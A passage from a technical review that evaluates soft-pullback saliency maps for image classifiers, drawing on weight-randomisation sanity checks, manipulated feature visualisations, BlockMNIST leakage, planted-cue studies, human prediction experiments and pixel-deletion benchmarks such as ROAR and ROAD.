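Satkiewicz displays soft pullbacks without this multiplication. PullbackAscent moves an image a few steps along its soft pullback, then subtracts the original photograph and displays the difference. A trace of the photograph can still remain, because the algorithm in Satkiewicz and colleagues' 2026 version clamps the pixels to their valid range after each step. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and a pixel has the value 0.95. A step of +0.1 can raise it by only 0.05, while a step of −0.1 takes full effect. If both steps are equally likely, the average change is −0.025, compared with 0 for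 a mid-grey pixel. Bright areas would therefore look slightly darker in the difference image, and dark areas slightly lighter, even if every step were pure noise.

The architecture can also create outlines. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one such filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. They showed that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active, so uniform areas get a uniform value and edges stand out.

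A one-dimensional example has six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Only the filter position that straddles the step has a positive sum, so only its gate opens. The gradient is −1 just left of the step, +1 just right of it and 0 elsewhere. Soft gates with $\tau = 0.3$ give about −0.47 and +0.47 at the same two pixels. In flat areas, every soft gate is ½ and neighbouring contributions cancel, except at the two ends of the row.

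Soft pullbacks can therefore show edges without any training. This is compatible with the earlier prediction that they would look mostly like noise in Nie and colleagues' random network, because that prediction relied on independent class weights averaging out. ResNet50 averages each final feature over all positions before applying the class weights, so each feature has the same class weight at every position, and outlines may survive. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that their analysis might extend to deeper networks, so experiments are needed to show how visible these outlines would be in a random ResNet50.

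They also cite *Deep image prior*, by Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, as evidence that architecture matters. It showed that networks that started from random weights and trained on only a single image could remove noise, increase resolution and fill in missing regions. Convolutional networks thus seem to favour natural-looking structure before they have seen a dataset, which might explain some of the coherence of soft pullbacks. But this does not explain well why an ostrich would appear in a map made from a picture of a church. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted their networks to the image they wanted to restore, and a random classifier has not been fitted to a picture of an ostrich.

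There is a little evidence that the architecture isn't the whole explanation. Satkiewicz found it harder, though still possible, to get equally good pictures from a newer set of trained weights for ResNet50. The architecture was the same, so the quality of the pictures must depend partly on the weights. But he suspects that the newer weights give the units' sums a different distribution. If so, the chosen temperature may have suited the older weights better.

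### Noise makes the test easier to pass

Noise alone can cause a large drop in similarity that looks like a good result. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that an explanation can score well because it contains a random component, which a faithful explanation should not have.

For example, suppose a map consists of a fixed outline of the photograph plus static that changes whenever the weights change. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is 1 without static, 0.5 if the static and the outline have equal variance, and 0.1 if the static has nine times the outline's variance. The outline is unlearned in all three cases, but the noisiest map scores best because its correlation is lowest.

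This matters for comparing gradients with soft pullbacks, because Satkiewicz designed soft pullbacks to remove static. On ResNet50, Satkiewicz and colleagues find that small changes to the image alter soft pullbacks far less than they alter gradients. A soft pullback could therefore do worse than a gradient on the similarity measures even if more of what it shows comes from training.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* also argues that randomising from the top leaves certain statistics of the network's activations nearly unchanged, so a map with little noise should keep some resemblance to the original. To illustrate this, the paper randomises a trained VGG-16 from layer 12 to the output, using five random seeds, and compares maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the logit backwards through the layers.

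In a soft pullback, the forward pass below the randomised layers doesn't change, so the lower gates and weights keep their trained values. The backward pass sends a different signal into them, and they turn it into a random mixture of learned patterns. Viewers may well recognise fur or feathers in the result. But the ostrich itself should disappear at the first stage, when the final layer is randomised, because the logit labelled "ostrich" then no longer has any connection with ostriches.

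### The verdict depends on the images and the network

A photograph usually has one main object, and maps from very different networks may all highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the data, and it proposed tasks that control for this. One task compared a model trained to name a shape, a model trained to name a digit, and a random model with the same architecture. In another, the image had two regions, and only one held the relevant picture, an espresso. The relevant model's maps covered only the espresso, while the other models' maps covered both regions.

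Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed these modified tests. According to the paper, an explanation must depend on the model, but these tests give no reason to prefer one method to the other. So a map may seem independent of training only because the photograph contains no other object to highlight.

Whether a method passes the test can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to several object detectors, which are programs that draw boxes around objects. In the trained networks, the maps for the edges of a box around a person highlighted parts such as the hands, eyes and face. The paper identifies one detector, FRN, as failing the test with this method. A pass on ResNet50 would therefore not guarantee a pass on VGG11 or DenseNet121, the other two networks in Satkiewicz's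 2025 experiments.

A method can also be modified to pass the test. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps of a VGG-16 network still showed a bird after several blocks were randomised. A modified version of LRP, which makes the classes compete for each pixel, removed much of the bird. But in a random network, the class that wins each pixel is probably close to random, which would break up the bird's outline even if the modified maps describe a trained network no better.

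More recently, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image classifier built from transformer layers, and found that the maps changed considerably when the weights were random. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because a program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and displayed the resulting static would pass every version of the test, although the static would explain nothing.

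Failing the randomisation test is more informative than passing it. A pattern that remains when every weight is random cannot have been learned, whatever it looks like. Passing shows that the map depends on the weights, and a recognisable pattern that disappears is good evidence that training produced it. Neither result shows that the classifier relies on the pattern. In the earlier ostrich example, randomising the weights would also remove the pink skin, even though it never decided a classification.

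### Are the gates learned, or only the weights?

Training changes both the gates and the weights that make up a soft pullback, so a learned picture need not come from learned gates.

Satkiewicz's theory gives the gates the larger role, and he cites Lakshminarayanan and Singh, who argue that the gates hold almost everything a ReLU network learns. An experiment can separate the role of the gates from that of the weights by freezing the gate patterns of a trained network and training new weights under them, then doing the same with the gates of an untrained network. The new weights start from scratch both times, so higher accuracy with the trained gates would mean that the gates had learned something. Satkiewicz reports that Lakshminarayanan and Singh's work supports this and finds that the adaptation of the gates is key to how well a network handles new data.

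Such accuracy results don't show what a soft pullback will look like, because new weights can be trained to use any information in the gates, including information that no viewer would recognise. Trained gates alone cannot produce an image of an ostrich, because the target "ostrich" is meaningless when the weights are random. Trained weights might produce one without trained gates, since setting every gate to ½ still gives a fixed template for each class.

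One could test this directly by recording the gate values from one network and using them in the backward pass of another with the same architecture. Combining trained and random gates with trained and random weights would give four maps for each photograph and target, without any retraining. If random gates with trained weights produced an equally clear ostrich, the picture would still come from learned weights, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned the gate patterns that Satkiewicz's theory depends on.

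The theory also requires the gates to settle early, but the July 2025 version allows them to be settled from the start of training. In that case, the features would be random, and the network would learn only how to weight them. For the features to be learned, the gates must change substantially before they settle. Lakshminarayanan and Singh's work supports the claim that the gates change substantially, but it does not by itself show that they settle early.

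Measuring individual gates could also make a network seem more stable than it is. Suppose that, in each layer, 95% of the gates that are open early in training are still open at the end. If the layers change independently, a path through 50 layers that is open early in training has about an 8% chance of still being open at the end. At 99% per layer, the chance is about 60%. ResNet50's skip connections make many of its paths shorter, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

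A better test would save copies of the network during training and combine each copy's gates with the final weights. If the important paths settle early, the resulting soft pullbacks should hardly change after the first few copies. Including a copy from before training would show whether the gates need training at all.

### The test that soft pullbacks still need

Neither the July 2025 paper by Satkiewicz and colleagues nor its latest version includes a weight-randomisation test. Their sanity check, Random Logit, compares the maps for two classes in the same trained network, so the weights stay the same. The latest version includes FusionPullback, which averages soft pullbacks over perturbed copies of the weights to improve the map, but the perturbations don't remove what training produced.

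The missing test should start by randomising only the final layer, then continue down one block at a time until every weight is random. A second series should randomise only the early layers and leave the final ones trained. Both series should use several random seeds and cover each architecture in the paper.

The gates must also be about as soft in the random networks as in the trained one. If the units' sums shrink from about 1 to about 0.01, a gate with $\tau = 0.3$ falls from 0.97 to 0.51, and the map changes for a reason unrelated to learned patterns. Researchers should therefore recompute the batch-normalisation statistics after each randomisation and adjust the temperature until the gate values have roughly the same spread as before. They could also shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

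The test should include PullbackAscent, because it produces the most striking pictures. In the July experiments, each step had a length of 20 and the total change could not exceed 100, with pixel values from −1 to 1. Random networks should get the same limits and number of steps. Subtracting the source photograph removes most of it from the picture, and ascents along random directions, clamped in the same way, would show what trace remains. All the pictures should share one brightness scale, because scaling each one separately, as Satkiewicz did, can make faint static look as strong as a real pattern.

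People should judge the results without seeing the photograph or being told the target class or whether the network was trained. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, and someone who knows that a column is labelled "ostrich" is much more likely to see a neck in the patterns. The judges might choose the target from ten classes, none of which is in the photograph. Guessing would give about 20 correct answers in 200 independent trials, and would be unlikely to give 30 or more.

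A separate classifier could judge many more pictures than people could, but it might respond to patterns that people can't see. Researchers could check this by testing it on pictures made by ordinary gradient ascent on the trained network, since Satkiewicz describes the features in those pictures as "barely discernible". If the classifier named the target class as often for them as for PullbackAscent's pictures, its answers would be a poor substitute for human judgement.

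| Network | If training on the labels produced the ostrich | What else might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer random | The ostrich disappears | Mixtures of learned textures |
| Upper half random | The ostrich disappears | Edges and simple textures |
| All layers random | The ostrich disappears | Outlines of the photograph |
| Trained on shuffled labels | The ostrich disappears | Textures learned from the photographs |

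The ostrich will very probably disappear in all four cases, because an untrained network has no obvious source for one. It is much less clear how sharp and coherent the remaining pictures will be. If they look almost as natural as the originals, much of the visual quality that makes soft pullbacks persuasive comes from the architecture and the photograph, and only what distinguishes one class from another is evidence of learning.

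## Tests in which the right answer is known

When a map of an ordinary classifier shows an ostrich's neck, nobody can tell whether it is right, because nobody knows in advance what the classifier uses. Some researchers therefore create cases where they know the answer. They either alter a network so that they know what drives one of its units, or design images in which only one part carries information about the label. They then check whether the resulting pictures match the known answer.

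### Networks altered to show false pictures

Researchers have falsified many kinds of explanation, including feature visualisations. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image meant to show what a unit responds to in general, whereas an input map applies to one photograph. The usual way to make a feature visualisation is to start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activation. PullbackAscent falls between input maps and feature visualisations because it starts from a photograph and moves it several steps towards a class.

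Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They showed that the usual method is unreliable by adding a "fooling circuit" to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. The researchers trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. They then wired up a new unit $A$, roughly as follows, with $k$ a large constant:

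$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(D - kE\big)$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E$ is 0, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a donut. With a small modification, the visualisation can show any image, such as the Mona Lisa. When the researchers changed the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ occasionally misclassified a photograph as synthetic.

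Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no such classifier. Feature visualisation usually drives units to much higher activations than any photograph does, so they gave a ResNet-50 extra units that stay at zero for natural images and respond only to those higher activations. Visualising each of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

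A fooling circuit would probably not make a single soft pullback misleading. At a photograph, $E$ is 1 and the donut branch has a sum far below zero, so even its soft gate is almost shut. As long as $E$ is flat around the photograph, the map shows feathers. PullbackAscent is more vulnerable because each step can take the image further from natural images. If $E$ switched to 0 during the ascent, the remaining steps would draw a donut. One could look for a milder version of this in an ordinary network by counting the units that are silent on photographs but become active during the ascent.

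Someone inspecting the architecture could find added units. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by adjusting only the existing weights. They trained the network to respond differently to the synthetic images that the search passes through, while keeping its responses to natural images roughly constant. In a ResNet-50, the picture for "wolf spider" took on the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. The manipulation could still be detected by comparing this picture with the photographs that most activated the unit. Of the 100 test images that had activated it most before the manipulation, about 72 remained in the top 100, and the highest-ranked ones still mostly showed wolf spiders.

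These networks were built to deceive, and Geirhos and colleagues call their manipulation a proof of concept. The manipulation shows that a picture can completely misrepresent how a unit responds to photographs while the classifier works as well as before. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such circuits, and there is no obvious reason it would. The same limit applies to the cancelling pair of units that can insert any picture into a soft pullback.

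### What happens in unaltered networks

To test whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues passed photographs and feature visualisations of the same classes through an unaltered Inception-V1. In each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

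In about the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas are. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

This is probably a little too strong. A pencil drawing of a cat would also activate the early layers differently from a photograph, yet it might still show the right feature. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level differences would be fine, but point out that the middle layers supposedly respond to parts of objects. If a picture shows the paws that a network uses, the units that respond to real paws should respond to it too. The rise in the last layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search maximised a unit in the final layer.

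The comparison needs adjusting for PullbackAscent. An image that started as a church still contains most of the church, so its activations will resemble those of other churches whatever the ascent has drawn on top. A fairer test would measure how the ascent towards "ostrich" changes the activations and compare this with the change from pasting a real ostrich into the same photograph. If the two changes involve largely the same units in the middle layers, the drawn neck at least affects the network as a real neck does.

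Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better visualisations of this kind cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose a perfect search finds the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values. Two units each see a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1. Both have activation 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first has activation 0.99 and the second 0.01, with straight lines between these points. Their visualisations are identical, so someone who has seen only the visualisations can do no better than guess that the activation at $x = 0.5$ is 0.5.

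The theorem extends this to neural networks, including those that minimise the error on a training set. For any unit, there is another with the same extremes for which the visualisations do not even reveal whether its activation on a new image is nearer the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often trained units behave so differently between the same extremes. It also doesn't cover soft pullbacks, which provide separate information at each photograph. But it is a good reason not to treat a few striking ascents as a description of how the network recognises ostriches, since an image with a very high ostrich logit reveals little about how the logit varies among ordinary photographs.

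### A digit and an empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed the BlockMNIST dataset so that the informative part of each image is known. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which looks the same in both classes and so gives no information about the label.

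Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers set every pixel of the uninformative block to zero, so the networks relied on the digit. But the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks. Only adversarially trained networks, whose gradients tend to be recognisable anyway, had gradients that highlighted the digit alone.

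Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient highlights places where informative features appear in other images. They call this feature leakage. To test it, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the square.

A network with two inputs shows how leakage works. Suppose one input equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other is 0, with the label's position varying from image to image. The score $x_1 + x_2$ always has the correct sign. For the image (1, 0), all the evidence is in the first input, but the gradient is (1, 1). The gradient is accurate, since raising $x_2$ would raise the score, but it marks the second position because evidence could appear there, even though the network relies only on the first input for this image. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result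 for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their model, the gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear and zero in the blocks where it never does.

The two-input network has no gates, so its soft pullback is the same as its gradient and softening does not help. In other networks, soft gates could make leakage worse. For example, a unit that detects a digit in the lower block might have a sum of −0.3 when that block contains only the square. Its hard gate is shut, so it adds nothing to the gradient. With $\tau = 0.3$, its soft gate is 0.27, so a faint digit appears in the map where the image has none.

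The effect could be large. For a simplified version of the data, Shah and colleagues conjecture that a robust classifier has two units for each possible position of the signal. Both units are inactive unless the signal is there, so the gradient is zero at every empty position. With weights of the size they give and $\tau = 0.3$, the soft pullback would assign each empty position about 74% of the value at the true one. If all the weights and biases were ten times larger, the classifier would make the same decisions but the leakage would almost vanish. How much soft pullbacks leak in practice therefore has to be measured, and BlockMNIST would be an easy place to start. Shah and colleagues found leakage in standard networks with all five of the other methods they tried, including guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad.

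Satkiewicz's pictures for classes absent from the photograph are an extreme case. When a soft pullback draws an ostrich on a photograph of a church, the pattern cannot show what the network used in that photograph, because the photograph contains no ostrich. At best, the pattern would raise the ostrich logit if it were present, so these pictures are an odd choice of evidence that the network relies on such features.

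### Planted cues and people who don't know about them

BlockMNIST has only two simple shapes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used more realistic images, namely X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of a single class one of three cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network can then identify that class from the cue instead of the bones or the dog.

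The researchers first confirmed that the network had learned this shortcut. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the chosen class, then recorded how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted the network as reliant on the cue if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time. They compared the reliant networks with normal ones, in which no cue caused a switch more than 10% of the time.

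They then computed maps for images that contained the tag and measured how similar each map was to an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Each cell in the table gives the structural similarity first for the reliant network and then for the normal one, whose score should be much lower.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
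| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

In most cells, the gap between the two numbers is small, so a map that highlights the tag is poor evidence that the network relies on it. Guided backpropagation scores highest for the networks that use the tag, but also for those that ignore it. For dogs, the gradient looks slightly more like the tag in the network that doesn't use it.

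Guided backpropagation, which fails the weight-randomisation test, has the largest gap for knees and dogs and nearly the largest for hands. This suggests that a method can fail the randomisation test and still be useful for some purposes. But this evidence is weak, because the ideal map is blank apart from the tag, so the similarity index may give high scores to any map that is mostly blank. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no clear outline to highlight.

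In practice, people often don't know which cue to look for, and the images they inspect may not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from networks that relied on the cue with maps from normal networks, using images without the cue. For the tag, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for gradient maps and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation maps. The researchers conclude that people would not discover the tag or the stripes from these maps. The gradient figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are, since independently trained networks may have different gradients anyway.

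They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each person saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. Some were told about possible spurious cues. Among people who were not told, no explanation led to a conclusive rejection of the classifier that relied on such cues. Their median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with predictions alone, so the maps may have raised some doubt. Knowing about the cues did not lower the SmoothGrad rating further. Only people who knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, rejected the classifier.

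*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. It also compares explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, using a measure intended for every type of explanation. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. A statistical measure may detect a difference between two sets of maps that a person looking at only one set would never notice.

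### Can people predict what the network will do?

If a picture helps someone understand a network, it should let them predict something they couldn't predict without it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

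Different groups of 50 people saw different reference images for the unit. Chance is 50%.

| What participants had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs that strongly activate the unit, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the more uniform area | 63% |

The last two rows are simple rules that the researchers applied without knowing anything about the unit. Most of the 17 points above chance with feature visualisations come from common sense about photographs. The visualisations added about 7 points, and ordinary photographs helped just as much. Zimmermann and colleagues took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result. The test is limited because a square of fixed size cannot cover exactly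 the feature that matters.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They showed people a synthetic visualisation of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it and heat maps of where it is active in them. The participants then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. Across six transformer-based image models, the median scores ranged from 71 to 86, with chance at 50.

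These scores depend on how the activation at the clicked point ranks among all the points in the image, with the average activation fixed at 50, so they are not percentages of correct answers. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, for example, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75. The heat map used as the correct answer comes from an explanation method, although a second method gave broadly the same ordering of the models. Because every participant saw photographs and synthetic images together, the study can't show whether the synthetic images contributed anything.

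Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier forced-choice task. In that task, people saw one set of images that activate a unit strongly and another set that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, apparently because people could still rule out the wrong answer. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline separately for each network.

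Confidence was a poor guide too. People were most confident when describing the features of a model called DINOv2, yet it had the lowest score in the clicking task, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least.

"Interpretable" can therefore mean at least two things. Satkiewicz's pictures are interpretable in the sense that viewers recognise an ostrich. In the stricter sense, viewers who see the pictures would have to predict how the ostrich logit responds to a change in a photograph more accurately than viewers who see only the photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues' task could test this for soft pullbacks with few changes. One group would see the photograph and its soft pullback, another the photograph and its gradient, and a third only the photograph.

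### A planted-cue test for soft pullbacks

A test of the July claim should separate patterns a network has learned from patterns it relies on. It should therefore use a cue that all the networks learn to recognise but only some rely on to choose a class.

One could take ten ImageNet classes, including ostrich and church, and paste one of ten small symbols at a random position in every photograph. For the first group of networks, each class has its own symbol, so every ostrich photograph has a triangle, for instance. For the second group, the symbols are assigned at random. Each network is also trained to name the symbol, using a second set of outputs. Both groups therefore learn to recognise triangles, but triangles help only the first group recognise ostriches.

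Before looking at any maps, the researchers would swap the symbols. If a network labels a church with the ostrich's triangle "ostrich" and an ostrich with the church's symbol "church", it relies on the symbol. The researchers could reasonably sort the networks using Adebayo and colleagues' thresholds of 85% and 10%. Swapping the symbols is better than erasing them because the networks have never seen a photograph without one.

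The main comparison would use PullbackAscent towards "ostrich" from photographs that contain neither an ostrich nor a triangle.

| Network | What its class decisions follow | What an accurate picture would show | What would count as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol matches the class | The symbol | A triangle | A bird, or no triangle |
| Symbol is random | The photographed object | Parts of a bird | A triangle |

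A bird in the first row would be the most important result. If swapping the symbols reverses the network's decisions whatever animal is in the photograph, the network does not rely on the bird. A recognisable, class-specific and learned ostrich in its map would then be a counterexample to the inference in the July abstract. This could well happen, because a network may learn to give long necks a little weight even though the triangle always outweighs them.

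A triangle in the second row would be a different kind of error. It would mean a pattern can appear in the ostrich map just because the network has learned it for another purpose. The researchers should also compute single soft pullbacks for photographs that do contain a triangle, since the table of tag results suggests that false alarms are most likely in those photographs.

Judges would see a set of maps from one network at a time and decide which group the network belongs to. With 20 networks, someone who guesses would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Only half the judges should know that the networks might use symbols, because a method is much less useful if it works only for people who already suspect the answer. Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation should go through the same procedure, and the temperature for the soft pullbacks should be chosen beforehand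 using other networks.

The experiment should then be repeated with a cue that has no outline, such as a slight blur or a faint tint over the whole image. Soft pullbacks might do well on triangles and still miss such cues, much as the older methods missed the blurred background. That would matter for ordinary ImageNet networks, which may depend on many faint features that people would not recognise in a picture. If the maps of a network that relies on a tint showed a convincing ostrich and no trace of the tint, a clean map from ResNet50 would be weak evidence that ResNet50 relies on the features we recognise in the map.

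## What happens when the pattern is removed from an image

Nobody has planted a cue in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, but researchers can still edit a photograph and check whether the classifier's decision changes. This test comes closest to the definition of reliance.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test ranks a photograph's pixels by their values in an input map, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a neutral colour such as grey, and runs the network on the result, repeating this with more and more pixels. If the map gives high values to the pixels the network relies on, the class's score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and with such a map the score should rise quickly. Deletion therefore mainly tests whether the highest-ranked pixels are necessary for a high score, while insertion mainly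 tests whether they are sufficient.

Both tests have the same confound. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change simply because the training data contained no photographs full of grey holes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered the same way, which reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was still in the images, but the original network could not use it. A steep fall in a deletion test may therefore occur only because the network was not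 trained on images with deleted pixels.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network is therefore trained and tested on images with the same kind of grey areas. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels held information that it could not recover from the rest. The table shows test accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, averaged over five networks. Lower numbers mean a better ranking.

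| How the pixels were ranked | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

When 50% or 90% of the pixels were removed, ranking pixels by gradient did worse than ranking them at random. Two methods that compute gradients for several noisy copies of the image did far better. One averages the squares of these gradients, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered over the image.

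They also found that squaring a single map before ranking its pixels helped slightly, probably because strongly negative values matter as much as strongly positive ones. The same should hold for soft pullbacks. A dark eye on a pale head may appear as a patch of negative values, which a ranking by signed value would delete last.

The main objection to ROAR is that the network it tests is not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) counters that ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

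Hooker and colleagues' artificial example supports the objection, though they present it as an argument for retraining. Each data point has 16 inputs. Only four carry any signal about the label, and that signal is weak, while all 16 share the same strong noise. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, deleting these inputs quickly ruined the accuracy of a linear model, which they regard as a wrong assessment of the ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs began to be deleted.

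But a linear model fitted to such data does use the 12 inputs, because they help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it. In a simpler case, there are three inputs, $z+n$, $-z+n$ and $n$, where the label is the sign of $z$ and the noise $n$ is usually much larger than $z$. A model can compute the first input minus the third, which equals $z$ exactly. If we then set the third input to zero, the model's score becomes $z+n$, and it does little better than chance. A model retrained without the third input can take half the difference between the first two and be right every time. ROAR correctly shows that the task can be done without the third input, even though the original model depended on it.

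The July claim concerns what particular trained networks do, so a ROAR score for soft pullbacks would mostly answer a different question.

### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue (*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, 2019). If a map marks a bird accurately, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise birds by that shape. Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives an accurate map a poor score.

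In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured how much the masks alone reveal about an image's class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels an attribution map marks for removal. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

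Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the holes harder to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour, 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues used eight explanation methods to check whether this helped. A good method should do well whether one removes the most important or the least important pixels first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the methods' rankings under the two orders were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new filling also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which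 cuts computing time by about 99% and, more importantly here, means that it tests the original network.

These correlations concern the order of eight methods, so they don't show that a given fall in accuracy is free of artefacts. Filling a wide gap in a large photograph from the gap's edges also produces a smooth smear, which few natural images contain.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023, updated 2026) argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry maps. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, because the blur filter does not use the network. Yet when they applied a Gaussian blur to maps from three datasets, the scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

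The shape of the removed area probably explains this. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, without using any map. A retrained network still reached 70.99% accuracy when they removed random single pixels, but only 28.15% when they removed one random rectangle. A network can guess the content of scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, whereas a solid block removes whole parts of the bird.

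They also prove that a map can score better after losing all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two random pixels and the label is the value of the first. Map A marks the pixel the model relies on, which is equally likely to be the first or the second. Map B always marks the first pixel, whatever the model uses. Deleting the marked pixel always destroys the label information with map B but only half the time with map A, so ROAR gives map B the better score.

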